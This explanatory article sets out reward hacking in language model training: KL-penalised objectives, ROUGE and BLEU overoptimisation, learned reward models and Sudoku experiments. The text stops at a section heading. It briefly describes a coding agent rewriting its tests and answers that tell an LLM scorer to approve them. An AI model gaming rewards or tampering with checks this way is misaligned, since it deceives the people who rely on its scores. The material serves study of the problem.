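# Reward hacking in language model text generation, and why preference comparisons are used in place of direct rewards

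## What does it mean to reward a text, and when is the reward hacked?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing so that it produces probable text, which can still be rude, false or irrelevant. One common remedy is to give each text a reward, a single number meant to express how good the text is, and then to favour texts with high rewards.

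Reward hacking occurs when training a model to maximise a reward raises the reward while the writing gets worse or fails to improve. People can write a reward by hand as a formula, but good prose is hard to capture in one. Developers therefore often ask people which of two texts is better, which is an easier question, and in most systems they use the answers to fit a second network that outputs a reward. Training still maximises a number, so hacking is still possible.

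### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Some procedure picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it picks an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The probability of the generated text is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

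Researchers call the procedure for choosing tokens decoding. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many versions in use. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. Near zero, sampling behaves like greedy decoding, and at high values all tokens become about equally likely.

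Maximizing a single score can produce text that nobody would write, even when the score is only the probability the model assigns to the text and no reward has been added. Welleck and colleagues collect evidence of this. In machine translation, exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty translation, and greedy decoding can get stuck repeating phrases. They borrow an analogy from coin flips. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the most probable run of 100 flips is all heads, but real runs usually include many tails.

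To add rewards, researchers usually recast the loop as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. In the version in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token appended, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. The reward is zero at every step until the end-of-text token, when the whole text is rewarded. The language model is the policy, the rule that gives each action its probability.

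A single score for a 300-token text doesn't show how much each sentence contributed to it. Some systems score parts of the text instead. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) set out to train a translation model with a reward for each word, learned from experts' annotations of translation errors. Usually, though, the text gets one score at the end. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the policy as a probability distribution over whole texts, each with its own reward, rather than modeling generation as a series of steps, and this is enough for most questions about reward hacking.

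### Where the number comes from

The true reward is the quality that designers care about. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish it from the proxy reward, the computable score that the optimisation uses. Usually nobody can look up the true reward of a text. Careful human judgement is about as close as anyone gets, but even that is unreliable. Korbak and colleagues cite two influential projects in which annotators agreed at rates of 68% and 72%, and they consider the idea of a ground truth problematic for that reason.

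A proxy may be a hand-written formula, such as ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. It may also be a network that developers fit to human judgments. These judgments can be absolute scores, where people rate each text on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, and the network learns to predict the rating. They can also be preference comparisons, where people pick the better of two texts that answer the same prompt, and the network learns to give the preferred text the higher reward. For comparisons, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of a preference depends on the gap between the two rewards.

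The term "reward model" covers both networks fitted to ratings and networks fitted to comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers often build one from comparisons by starting with the language model itself and adding a layer that outputs one number. Another language model can also replace the human judges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward model then approximates another model's approximation of human values.

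Whatever its origin, the finished proxy has the same form. A prompt and a text go in, and a number comes out.

### Selecting texts and training models

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-n, which doesn't require training the model. A program draws n texts from the model for the same prompt, computes the proxy reward of each, and returns the one with the highest reward. Because this needs no access to the model's internals, it is popular with people who can use a model only through a commercial interface. Its drawback is that every answer takes n times as much generation. Welleck and colleagues report one experiment in which best-of-1024 was competitive with a model that had gone through reward training.

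Search applies the reward earlier, while the text is still incomplete. Welleck and colleagues describe a method that takes the k most probable next tokens, computes a reward for the partial text ending in each one, adds a multiple of that reward to the model's score for the token, and then samples the next token using the adjusted scores. This requires a reward that can meaningfully score half a sentence, which is harder to obtain than a reward for finished text.

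Reinforcement learning changes the model instead. In the simplest scheme that Han and Hu describe, the training program samples a group of texts for one prompt, computes their rewards and subtracts the group's average from each. It then adjusts the network's weights so that texts above the average become more probable and texts below it less probable. For example, if four answers have rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 8, the average is 4 and the differences are −2, −1, −1 and +4. Every token in the last answer receives the same +4, including any padding that did not raise the reward.

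Selection takes extra computation on every request, while training takes it once and changes everything the model writes afterwards. Pang and colleagues argue that the choice of optimiser is a separate issue from reward hacking, because any method that is good at finding texts with high rewards will also find texts that don't deserve them.

### Expected reward minus a penalty

Suppose training maximises the expected reward and nothing else. Korbak and colleagues show where this ends. The best policy puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, or spreads it over several if they tie. This holds even if the reward is perfect. To prevent it, developers add a second term that measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, the model as it stood before any reward:

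$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y a text, r the proxy reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over texts drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each text is under π than under π_ref. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues say this penalty keeps the policy among texts on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the output.

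Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, place this objective at the core of most alignment methods, both those that train and those that select. It has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Physicists have long known this form as the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) also traces it through control theory and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

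To illustrate the formula, suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a news story and the model can produce only three texts. Text A is one vague sentence, with a reference probability of 60% and a proxy reward of 0. Text B is an accurate summary, with a reference probability of 35% and a proxy reward of 1. Text C pads a thin summary with repetition. Its reference probability is only 5%, but its proxy reward is 2, which is higher than it deserves. Careful readers, using a different scale, would give A a 2, B a 5 and C a 1.

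When β is 1, the factors exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.95 and 0.37, which add up to 1.92. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 31% for A, 50% for B and 19% for C. The same steps with smaller values of β give the rest of the table.

| β | A (vague) | B (accurate) | C (padded) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL divergence |
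|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.45 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 50% | 19% | 0.88 | 3.29 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 44% | 46% | 1.36 | 2.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 11% | 88% | 1.88 | 1.46 | 2.39 |
| approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The β = 1 row is a good compromise. Its expected proxy reward minus its KL divergence is 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the unchanged reference model. Always producing C gives the top reward of 2 but has a KL divergence of 3.00, for a total of −1.00.

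The exponential makes the result very sensitive to β. Halving β squares every factor, so text C's factor rises from 7.39 to 54.6, and its share of the output rises from a fifth to nearly half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a text with zero reference probability stays at zero however high its reward. This offers little protection in practice, because language models give nearly every text some tiny probability.

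Adding 100 to all three rewards does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two rewards lead to the same optimal policy, and the same predicted preferences between texts, if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons therefore leave the reward's zero point undetermined, but finding the optimal policy does not require it.

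Nobody can fill in such a table for real texts, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write, and Khalaf and colleagues point out that the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Training instead approximates the solution by repeated small updates on sampled texts. These updates usually aim to maximise each text's reward minus β times its log-ratio.

Best-of-n approximates the same family of distributions, with n in place of β. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probabilities. In the toy case, the rare, overrated text C is selected whenever at least one of the n draws is C, so its probability is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That comes to 19% for n = 4, 56% for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64.

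Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n−1)/n, which many papers report as the KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. For the toy case with n = 4, the formula gives 0.64, and the exact value is 0.50. The approximation is good when every text is very improbable, but it can be far off when one answer is common. In their two-answer example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. A plot of quality against the formula can therefore overstate how far selection has moved the output.

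### When a reward counts as hacked

Pang and colleagues give the common working definition of reward hacking, in which the proxy reward increases while the true reward decreases or stays stable. The definition should also require that the cause is the optimisation exploiting errors in the proxy. Otherwise, any unrelated fault that lowered quality during training would count.

In the table, the expected proxy reward and the expected true reward both rise between the reference model and β = 1, so the reward is not hacked, even though padded text becomes almost four times as common. Between β = 1 and β = 0.5, the reward is hacked, because the expected proxy reward rises from 0.88 to 1.36 while the expected true reward falls from 3.29 to 2.85. The true reward peaks at a β of about 1.05, and continuing to optimise the proxy past such a peak is called overoptimisation.

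Khalaf and colleagues call the setting at the peak the hacking threshold, and they define hacking at generation time as the decline beyond it. They give a separate name to immediate decline, in which any optimisation harms the true reward. Under Pang and colleagues' broader wording, this is hacking too. That seems right, since a proxy should not be exempt because it does harm from the first step. The flat case also occurs in two reasoning tasks that *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) examines, where accuracy on the training problems rises drastically while accuracy on held-out problems stagnates or fluctuates.

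By this definition, hacking is a change in averages under optimisation, in which bad texts become more common because their proxy rewards are too high. A bad text alone is not evidence of hacking, because the reference model in the example produces the padded summary one time in twenty before anyone has applied a reward. A bad text with a low proxy reward is not evidence either, because the proxy scored it correctly.

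Failed optimisation differs in that the proxy reward itself stays low. Korbak and colleagues separate the two faults by splitting the work into defining a target distribution and approximating it. Suppose a developer trains at β = 0.5 and the expected proxy reward ends at 0.50 instead of the 1.36 in the table. The output may well be poor, but the training is at fault, and a better reward would not fix that. Weak optimisation can also hide a bad proxy. If training stalls near the values in the β = 1 row, text C looks like a minor problem, and its overrated score becomes apparent only after someone improves the training.

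Loss of variety is also distinct from reward hacking. A policy that gives the same excellent answer every time may have maximised a flawless reward, and Korbak and colleagues insist that this collapse is different from a misspecified reward. Neither of the two rewards can measure the loss of variety when computed on one text at a time.

Papers differ in whether the term they use covers tampering, which means interfering with the mechanism that computes the reward, as when a coding agent rewrites the test meant to check its work. Wang and colleagues count tampering as the most extreme level of reward hacking, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also counts manipulation of the execution environment as reward hacking. Pang and colleagues accept that tampering is a form of reward hacking, so they instead use "reward gaming" for the narrower problem in which the scoring mechanism stays intact and only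 the texts change.

For text generation, the narrow sense of reward hacking, which excludes tampering, is more useful because tampering and undeserved scores need different remedies. Preventing tampering means protecting files and logs, while a summary with an undeserved score calls for a better reward or gentler optimisation. The distinction is less clear when the scorer is itself a language model, because an answer can contain a sentence that instructs the scorer to approve it. This is still reward hacking in the narrow sense, since the scoring program has not changed, but it is close to tampering.

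### Answers that grow longer

Length is a hard case for the definition. Wang and colleagues call exploiting writing style, particularly length, the most common form of reward hacking. They argue that raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate and may prefer long ones because length seems to indicate thoroughness. The reward model learns that preference, and training then makes the answers longer. They cite Singhal and colleagues, who found that responses grew during training through repeated statements and empty phrases, and that a large portion of the measured gains in standard pipelines came from length.

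Whether this is hacking depends on what counts as the true reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) lists answer length among the spurious features that a reward model may learn, meaning features merely correlated with the true objective, and gives human preference as an example of that objective. In that case, calling length spurious implies that the reward model scores long answers higher than the raters would. But if the raters do like length, the reward model may be predicting their preferences perfectly. Longer answers then raise both the score and the raters' approval, so producing them is not hacking if that approval is the true reward.

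Calling the longer answers hacked, then, assumes that the raters' quick verdict is itself a proxy. The true reward would be something like the judgement of the same people with more time, or of a reader who has to act on the answer. This position is defensible and fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which a shorter answer may be better than the one the raters chose. But it is a claim about what designers want, so measuring the reward model cannot settle it.

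Under the stricter standard, whether longer answers count as reward hacking depends on what the extra words contain. Suppose training raises the average answer length from 150 words to 250. If the added hundred words contain a worked example and a needed warning, careful readers will rate the answers higher, and the added length is an improvement. If they restate the first paragraph, the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls or stays flat, which meets the definition of reward hacking.

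Training in practice probably produces a mixture of real and false gains, and the definition is less helpful there because it depends only on the net effect. Suppose the average proxy reward rises by 1.0, with 0.3 from new content and 0.7 from padding, and careful readers find the answers slightly better on balance. This is not hacking under the definition, because the average proxy reward and the readers' average rating both rose, even though most of the gain in proxy reward came from padding.

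A more direct test keeps the content fixed and varies the length. If the reward model prefers the longer of two versions that say the same thing, and careful readers don't, the proxy contains an error, regardless of the average results so far. According to Wang and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that reward models that score the separate steps of an argument gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic stayed the same. Such an error exists before optimisation begins, but the damage it does depends on how strong the optimisation is and whether improving the content remains an easier way to gain reward than adding words.

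## What goes wrong when a hand-written formula is the reward?

Between about 2015 and 2018, researchers who trained text generators on a reward mostly used an existing formula. Translation and summarisation each had an automatic test score that counted the words a machine's output shared with a reference text that a person had written for the same input. The scores took little computation, and researchers already used them to compare systems. Maximising them often failed to improve the writing, and in the best-documented case made it much worse.

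### Why test scores became rewards

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gave two reasons for training on these scores. Models at the time learned only by predicting the next word of human-written text. The first reason was that a model always continued correct text during training but had to continue its own text when generating, so one odd word could lead to another. Ranzato and colleagues call this exposure bias. The second was that researchers trained the model to predict single words but judged it on how much a finished text overlapped with the reference.

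Ordinary training can't use an overlap score directly. It relies on measuring how the score changes when the network's weights change slightly, and a count of matching words either jumps or stays the same. Reinforcement learning needs only the score of a sampled text, but it has to start from a decent model. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a random model will almost never write anything that scores. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started with a model that could already predict words and gradually switched its training to the reward. It beat word-prediction models on summarisation, translation and image captioning, as measured by the same kind of score it had trained on. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) described the approach as effective but unstable.

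The usual score for translation was BLEU. It takes the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares into one number. Without a correction, very short outputs can score too well. The output "on Monday", for example, gets full marks for single words if the reference contains both of them. BLEU therefore included a brevity penalty even before anyone trained a model on it. If the output has c words and the reference has r, the formula multiplies the score by exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r. For a two-word output and a seven-word reference, that factor is 0.08.

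### Counting shared words

The usual scores for summarisation were the ROUGE family. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with a reference summary. Its common form is twice that count divided by the total number of words in the two texts, so it runs from 0 to 1.

The reference "the storm closed the airport on Monday" has seven words. The scramble "the airport the storm on Monday closed" contains the same seven, so its ROUGE-1 is 14/14, or 1.0. The paraphrase "Flights stopped on Monday because of bad weather" has eight words and shares only "on" and "Monday" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 4/15, or about 0.27.

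Two variants of ROUGE-1 partly account for word order. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the airport the storm on Monday closed" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| "the storm closed the airport on Sunday" | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| "Flights stopped on Monday because of bad weather" | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

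Both related formulas give the scrambled sentence a lower score, but they don't raise the score of the paraphrase, and they score a sentence with the wrong day highest. These faults matter more when the score is the reward than when it is only used for testing. A model that has only learned to imitate human text rarely produces scrambled sentences, but training on the score favours whatever scores well.

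### Higher ROUGE, worse summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with a human-written summary. They first trained it to predict each next word of the human summaries. They then trained one version further on ROUGE-L alone, and another on both ROUGE-L and next-word prediction. For the ROUGE-L training, the network wrote two summaries of each article, one by sampling and one by always choosing the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if its ROUGE-L score was higher than the other summary's, and less probable if it was lower.

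They then took 100 test articles and had five people rate each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, without knowing which system had written it. ROUGE scores here are out of 100.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

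Training on the reward alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries. Relevance also fell, which is more surprising, because a summary that shares more words with a human one should tend to cover more of the same points. The proxy reward rose while the true reward fell, which fits any of the usual definitions of reward hacking.

One test article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only version's summary opens with two good sentences, then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." and ends with a lone "And". It scored highest on ROUGE-1, with 50.00 against 41.58 for the ordinary version and 44.00 for the combined one. Paulus and colleagues report that short, cut-off sentences near the end were the most common readability fault.

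The text with the highest possible ROUGE-L is the reference, which reads well, but the network writes its summary without access to it. Training can therefore only favour words that are likely to match whatever a person wrote, and a loose string of likely words is probably safer than a full sentence in one particular phrasing. With ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

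Adding next-word training fixed the readability problem. This training penalizes fragments, because human summaries almost never contain them, so it works much like the KL penalty in later systems. The combined version scored higher than the ordinary one, but only by about 0.3 points on each rating, and Paulus and colleagues give no error bars. The 2.58-point drop in readability under the reward alone is much harder to attribute to chance. The combined version's summaries could still be wrong. Its summary of the Button article describes him as somebody's team mate for 11 races in Bahrain, which the article does not claim.

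A year earlier, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) had reported a reward that raised BLEU but not human ratings. Google's engineers trained an English–French system on a sentence-level variant of BLEU, also mixed with next-word training. The reward raised BLEU for a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters scored 500 examples from 0 to 6, and the translations averaged 4.46 without the reward and 4.44 with it. The engineers suggested that the sample might be too small, that the BLEU gain might be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU might not match what people value in a translation. They left reward training out of their experiments on Google's much larger production data.

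### The most probable translation is often empty

A badly chosen objective can also do damage without reward training, for example when a system searches for the most probable text. The model learns its probabilities from data, but people decided that the system should return the most probable text, so likelihood is in that sense a hand-chosen reward too.

Researchers rarely noticed how poor a choice the most probable text was, because their search methods seldom found it. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds it. Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than a finished one.

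For 51.8% of the 2,169 sentences in an English–German test set, the translation model's most probable output was an empty translation. Always choosing the most probable output gave a BLEU score of 2.1. Beam search, which kept ten partial translations at a time, scored 30.3 on the same set. It failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and those failures kept its output usable. A larger model did better, but its most probable output was still empty for about a quarter of the sentences.

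Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and the model is fairly confident in each, giving it a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. If the model gives a 0.1% chance to ending the text immediately, the empty translation is more probable than the good one.

The standard fix is length normalisation, which divides the log probability by the number of tokens. In the example, the good translation then scores higher, at −0.36 against −6.9 for the empty one. Stahlberg and Byrne tested normalisation on the roughly half of the test set where exact search under length constraints was fast enough. It raised the BLEU of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 and made the translations about the right length. But beam search scored 37.0 on the same sentences without normalisation and 36.3 with it. They conclude that normalisation corrects the length without fixing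 the model's underlying error. A cruder fix, which required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, left many clustered between 0.3 and 0.5 of the source length.

Searching harder for a more probable text can make the translation worse. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, plots this for one English–German system. BLEU peaks when beam search keeps ten partial texts, then declines as it keeps more and the outputs become too short. Overoptimisation follows the same pattern, with more training in place of more search.

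### Why formulas are brittle

A good summary must be faithful to the article, grammatical, sensibly ordered, complete on the main points and reasonably short, and failing on any one of these can spoil it. ROUGE-1 measures only which words appear. That would be enough if the optimiser could choose only among sensible summaries, because among those, more shared words probably mean better coverage.

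But the optimiser can choose from everything the model could write. Stahlberg and Byrne point out that, with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. Bad texts with high scores are common among that many possible texts. The seven words of the storm sentence can be arranged in 2,520 orders, all with a ROUGE-1 of 1.0, but only a handful are English sentences with the right meaning.

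The natural response to a gap in the formula is to add a term for it, but each new term needs a weight, which is hard to choose in advance. Google's engineers added two terms to the probability score that guides beam search in their translation system, one to normalise for length and one to penalise leaving parts of the source sentence untranslated. Without them, BLEU was 30.3. Setting both to a strength of 0.2 raised it to 31.4, but setting both to 1.0 lowered it to 27.2. On a model that had also been trained with a reward, the best settings added only about 0.2 points, so weights chosen for one model may not suit another. The engineers tried six strengths for each term, which makes 36 combinations, and five terms tested the same way would need 7,776.

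Adding terms to the formula also creates new ways to exploit it. ROUGE-2 gives more weight to word order than ROUGE-1 does, but training on it produced overlong summaries. Paulus and colleagues barred their systems from repeating any three-word sequence, since human summaries almost never do. This prevents loops but doesn't keep sentences from stopping halfway.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this kind of argument into a theorem. In their model, a person cares about some number of attributes of the world, and the proxy reward depends on only some of them. An optimiser gradually changes the world to raise the proxy. Under the theorem's conditions, the person's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever route the optimiser takes. The conditions are substantial:

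- Utility rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same, and the proxy likewise rises with every attribute it includes.
- All the attributes draw on a shared limit, so that once the world reaches it, more of one means less of another.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall very low.
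- The optimiser pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Optimising the proxy at first raises utility too, which reaches 20 at 5, 5, 5 and 5. Further optimisation lowers utility, and when the proxy reaches its maximum at 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

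Text fits these conditions only loosely. Overlap and readability compete in practice because the model has to write without the reference and has a limited number of words, but they don't have to compete, since the reference does well on both. The unlimited loss in the theorem is also hard to apply to a summary, which at some point is useless. Early gains on an incomplete proxy are still no evidence that further optimisation is safe.

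Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first applies if the optimiser can hold every attribute the proxy leaves out at its current level. A suitably built proxy then rises only when utility does. Paulus and colleagues did roughly this with next-word training, which kept their summaries close to normal prose. The second remedy is for the person to keep revising the proxy as the results come in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can give steady improvement if the changes between revisions are small, the optimiser wastes nothing and each new proxy includes the attributes that matter most at that point.

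*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to contracts between people, which also leave things out. It argues that researchers should treat misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem, not merely the result of poor engineering. This seems generally right for open-ended writing, though some formulas have worked.

### Was the formula always to blame?

*Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a system that corrects learners' English, trained with an overlap score related to BLEU as its reward. The system beat ordinary next-word training on that score and in human evaluation. The task is narrow, since a corrected sentence usually stays close to the original. The test data also had four human corrections per sentence, so a good answer had a fair chance of matching one of them.

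In other cases the optimiser may be part of the problem. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) trained a translation system with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. Repeating the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, gave a BLEU of 30.72.

A constant reward can change a model because training reinforces only the words the model samples, which are mostly words that were already probable. In simulations by Choshen and colleagues, training could move the best word into first place within 100,000 steps if it started second, but not if it started third or fourth. In their real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time. If this explanation is right, reward training mostly reinforces what a model already does, and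 the lack of improvement in Google's human ratings might be due to weak training as much as to a bad formula.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer ran similar tests with more varied training methods in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), and disagreed. A constant reward gave no notable gain. Real rewards added only about half a point of BLEU on the kind of text the system had already been trained on. When they adapted it to a new kind of text, the basic method gained about 2.3 points. Subtracting the average reward and sampling slightly less varied translations raised the gain to 4.5, and a method that compares several translations of each sentence reached 6.7. This is good evidence that training can improve an overlap reward when there is something to learn. But BLEU was both the reward and the measure of success, so the result doesn't show that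 readers would prefer the translations.

Weak training is a less likely explanation for the failure in summarisation, because ROUGE-L rose by 3.6 points while the summaries got much worse. Paulus and colleagues report no run with a constant reward, so the training method could still have caused some of the decline.

A recent experiment suggests that overlap rewards can work in some settings. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward to train modern language models to follow general instructions. They first checked how often BLEU agreed with users' choices on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers. With five references written by strong language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time, and the best reward model agreed 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

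They then trained several models on 5,000 prompts. For one with 7 billion parameters, the average over four benchmarks, scored by another language model, rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward and to 45.9 with a reward model. Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which training had produced them. One judge found the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other judge in 52.5%. Both judges were co-authors, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

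The quality here comes much more from the references than from the formula. A strong model's answer is usually accurate, well ordered and complete, so an output that matches it closely tends to share those features, even though BLEU doesn't measure them directly. When a very small model wrote the references, agreement with users dropped to 60.9%, lower than for picking the longer answer. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct answers can be written quite differently.

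References can't be the whole explanation, because Paulus and colleagues had human-written ones. Chang and colleagues also credit better training algorithms and stronger starting models. The short training probably helped too. One pass over 5,000 prompts may not move a fluent model far enough from its normal writing to produce the bad texts that score well, and Chang and colleagues did not fully explore longer training.

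### What replaced overlap rewards

The experiments on summaries and translations from 2015 to 2018 used networks that are now outdated, and most developers have since stopped using word overlap as a training reward for open-ended text. One alternative was to replace overlap with a score from a network trained on human ratings. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) reports on translation systems trained with such a score, called BLEURT. BLEU fell from 30.21 to 28.94 for German to English and from 28.81 to 20.75 for Japanese to English, but human raters found that the translations left out less of the meaning. Fluency did not improve significantly, and the effect on adequacy was uneven.

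Developers of general-purpose language models usually replace the formula with a reward model, most often one fitted to preference comparisons. Chang and colleagues describe such models as central to current practice but expensive, because they need large amounts of human data. Developers still use formulas mainly where a program can check the result, for example by comparing a numerical answer or running a unit test. For other tasks, they let a network learn the features of good writing from examples of what people prefer instead of trying to list those features themselves.

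## Why does a reward learned from human judgements fail too?

A learned reward comes from a network that developers fit to human judgements of texts. The kinds of judgement Pang and colleagues list include ratings, comparisons and marks on the passages that contain errors. Unlike word counting, such a network can give a good paraphrase a high score. But it also picks up patterns unrelated to quality, and a text generator trained on its scores can end up producing little besides those patterns.

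### Fitting a network to judgements

For ratings on a scale, training usually shrinks the squared difference between the network's output and the human rating. For yes-or-no labels, the network outputs a probability f that the label is yes, and training minimises the cross-entropy:

$$-\big[\,s\log f+(1-s)\log(1-f)\,\big]$$

Here the label s is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the label is yes and 2.30 if it is no, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. For error marks, the same loss applies to each token, with a label for whether the token lies inside a marked error.

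Any feature that helps predict the labels lowers the reward model's training loss, whether or not it relates to quality. If all the careful answers in the data open with a greeting, the greeting predicts the label as well as carefulness does and is much easier to detect.

Developers test the network on held-out data, which are judged texts not used in its training. These usually come from the same systems and raters as the training texts, so high accuracy means the network predicts judgements well on similar texts. That accuracy does not reliably predict how well the network will judge texts written during optimisation, because the optimiser keeps changing what the model writes towards whatever scores well.

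When good texts are rare, even a small error rate can make many of a classifier's approvals wrong. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 texts, of which 10 are good, and a classifier correctly judges 99% of both the good and the bad ones. It approves about 10 good texts and about 10 bad ones, so half of its approvals are wrong. Training then makes approved texts more common. If the bad ones share a simple feature, such as a stock phrase, the generator can learn to produce them more easily than it can learn to write well.

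### Three flawed sets of Sudokus

Pang and colleagues ran their experiments in 2022 on small, specialised networks that are very different from today's chatbots. They turned Sudoku into a text generation task so that they would know the true reward exactly. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a completed grid, read row by row, and has to write the rest. The grid is valid if no row, column or 3-by-3 block repeats a number. The reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid is valid. They trained three classifiers, each on data with a different flaw.

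| Flaw in the classifier's training data | Accuracy on held-out data | Average reward of the generator's grids | Share of its grids that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, have the label "valid" | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Almost every invalid grid repeats a number in its last nine cells | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

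The figures in the middle row cover the first 1,500 training steps. In all three cases, the classifier passed its test easily, but the generator trained with it produced mostly invalid grids that received high rewards.

### When the labels are wrong

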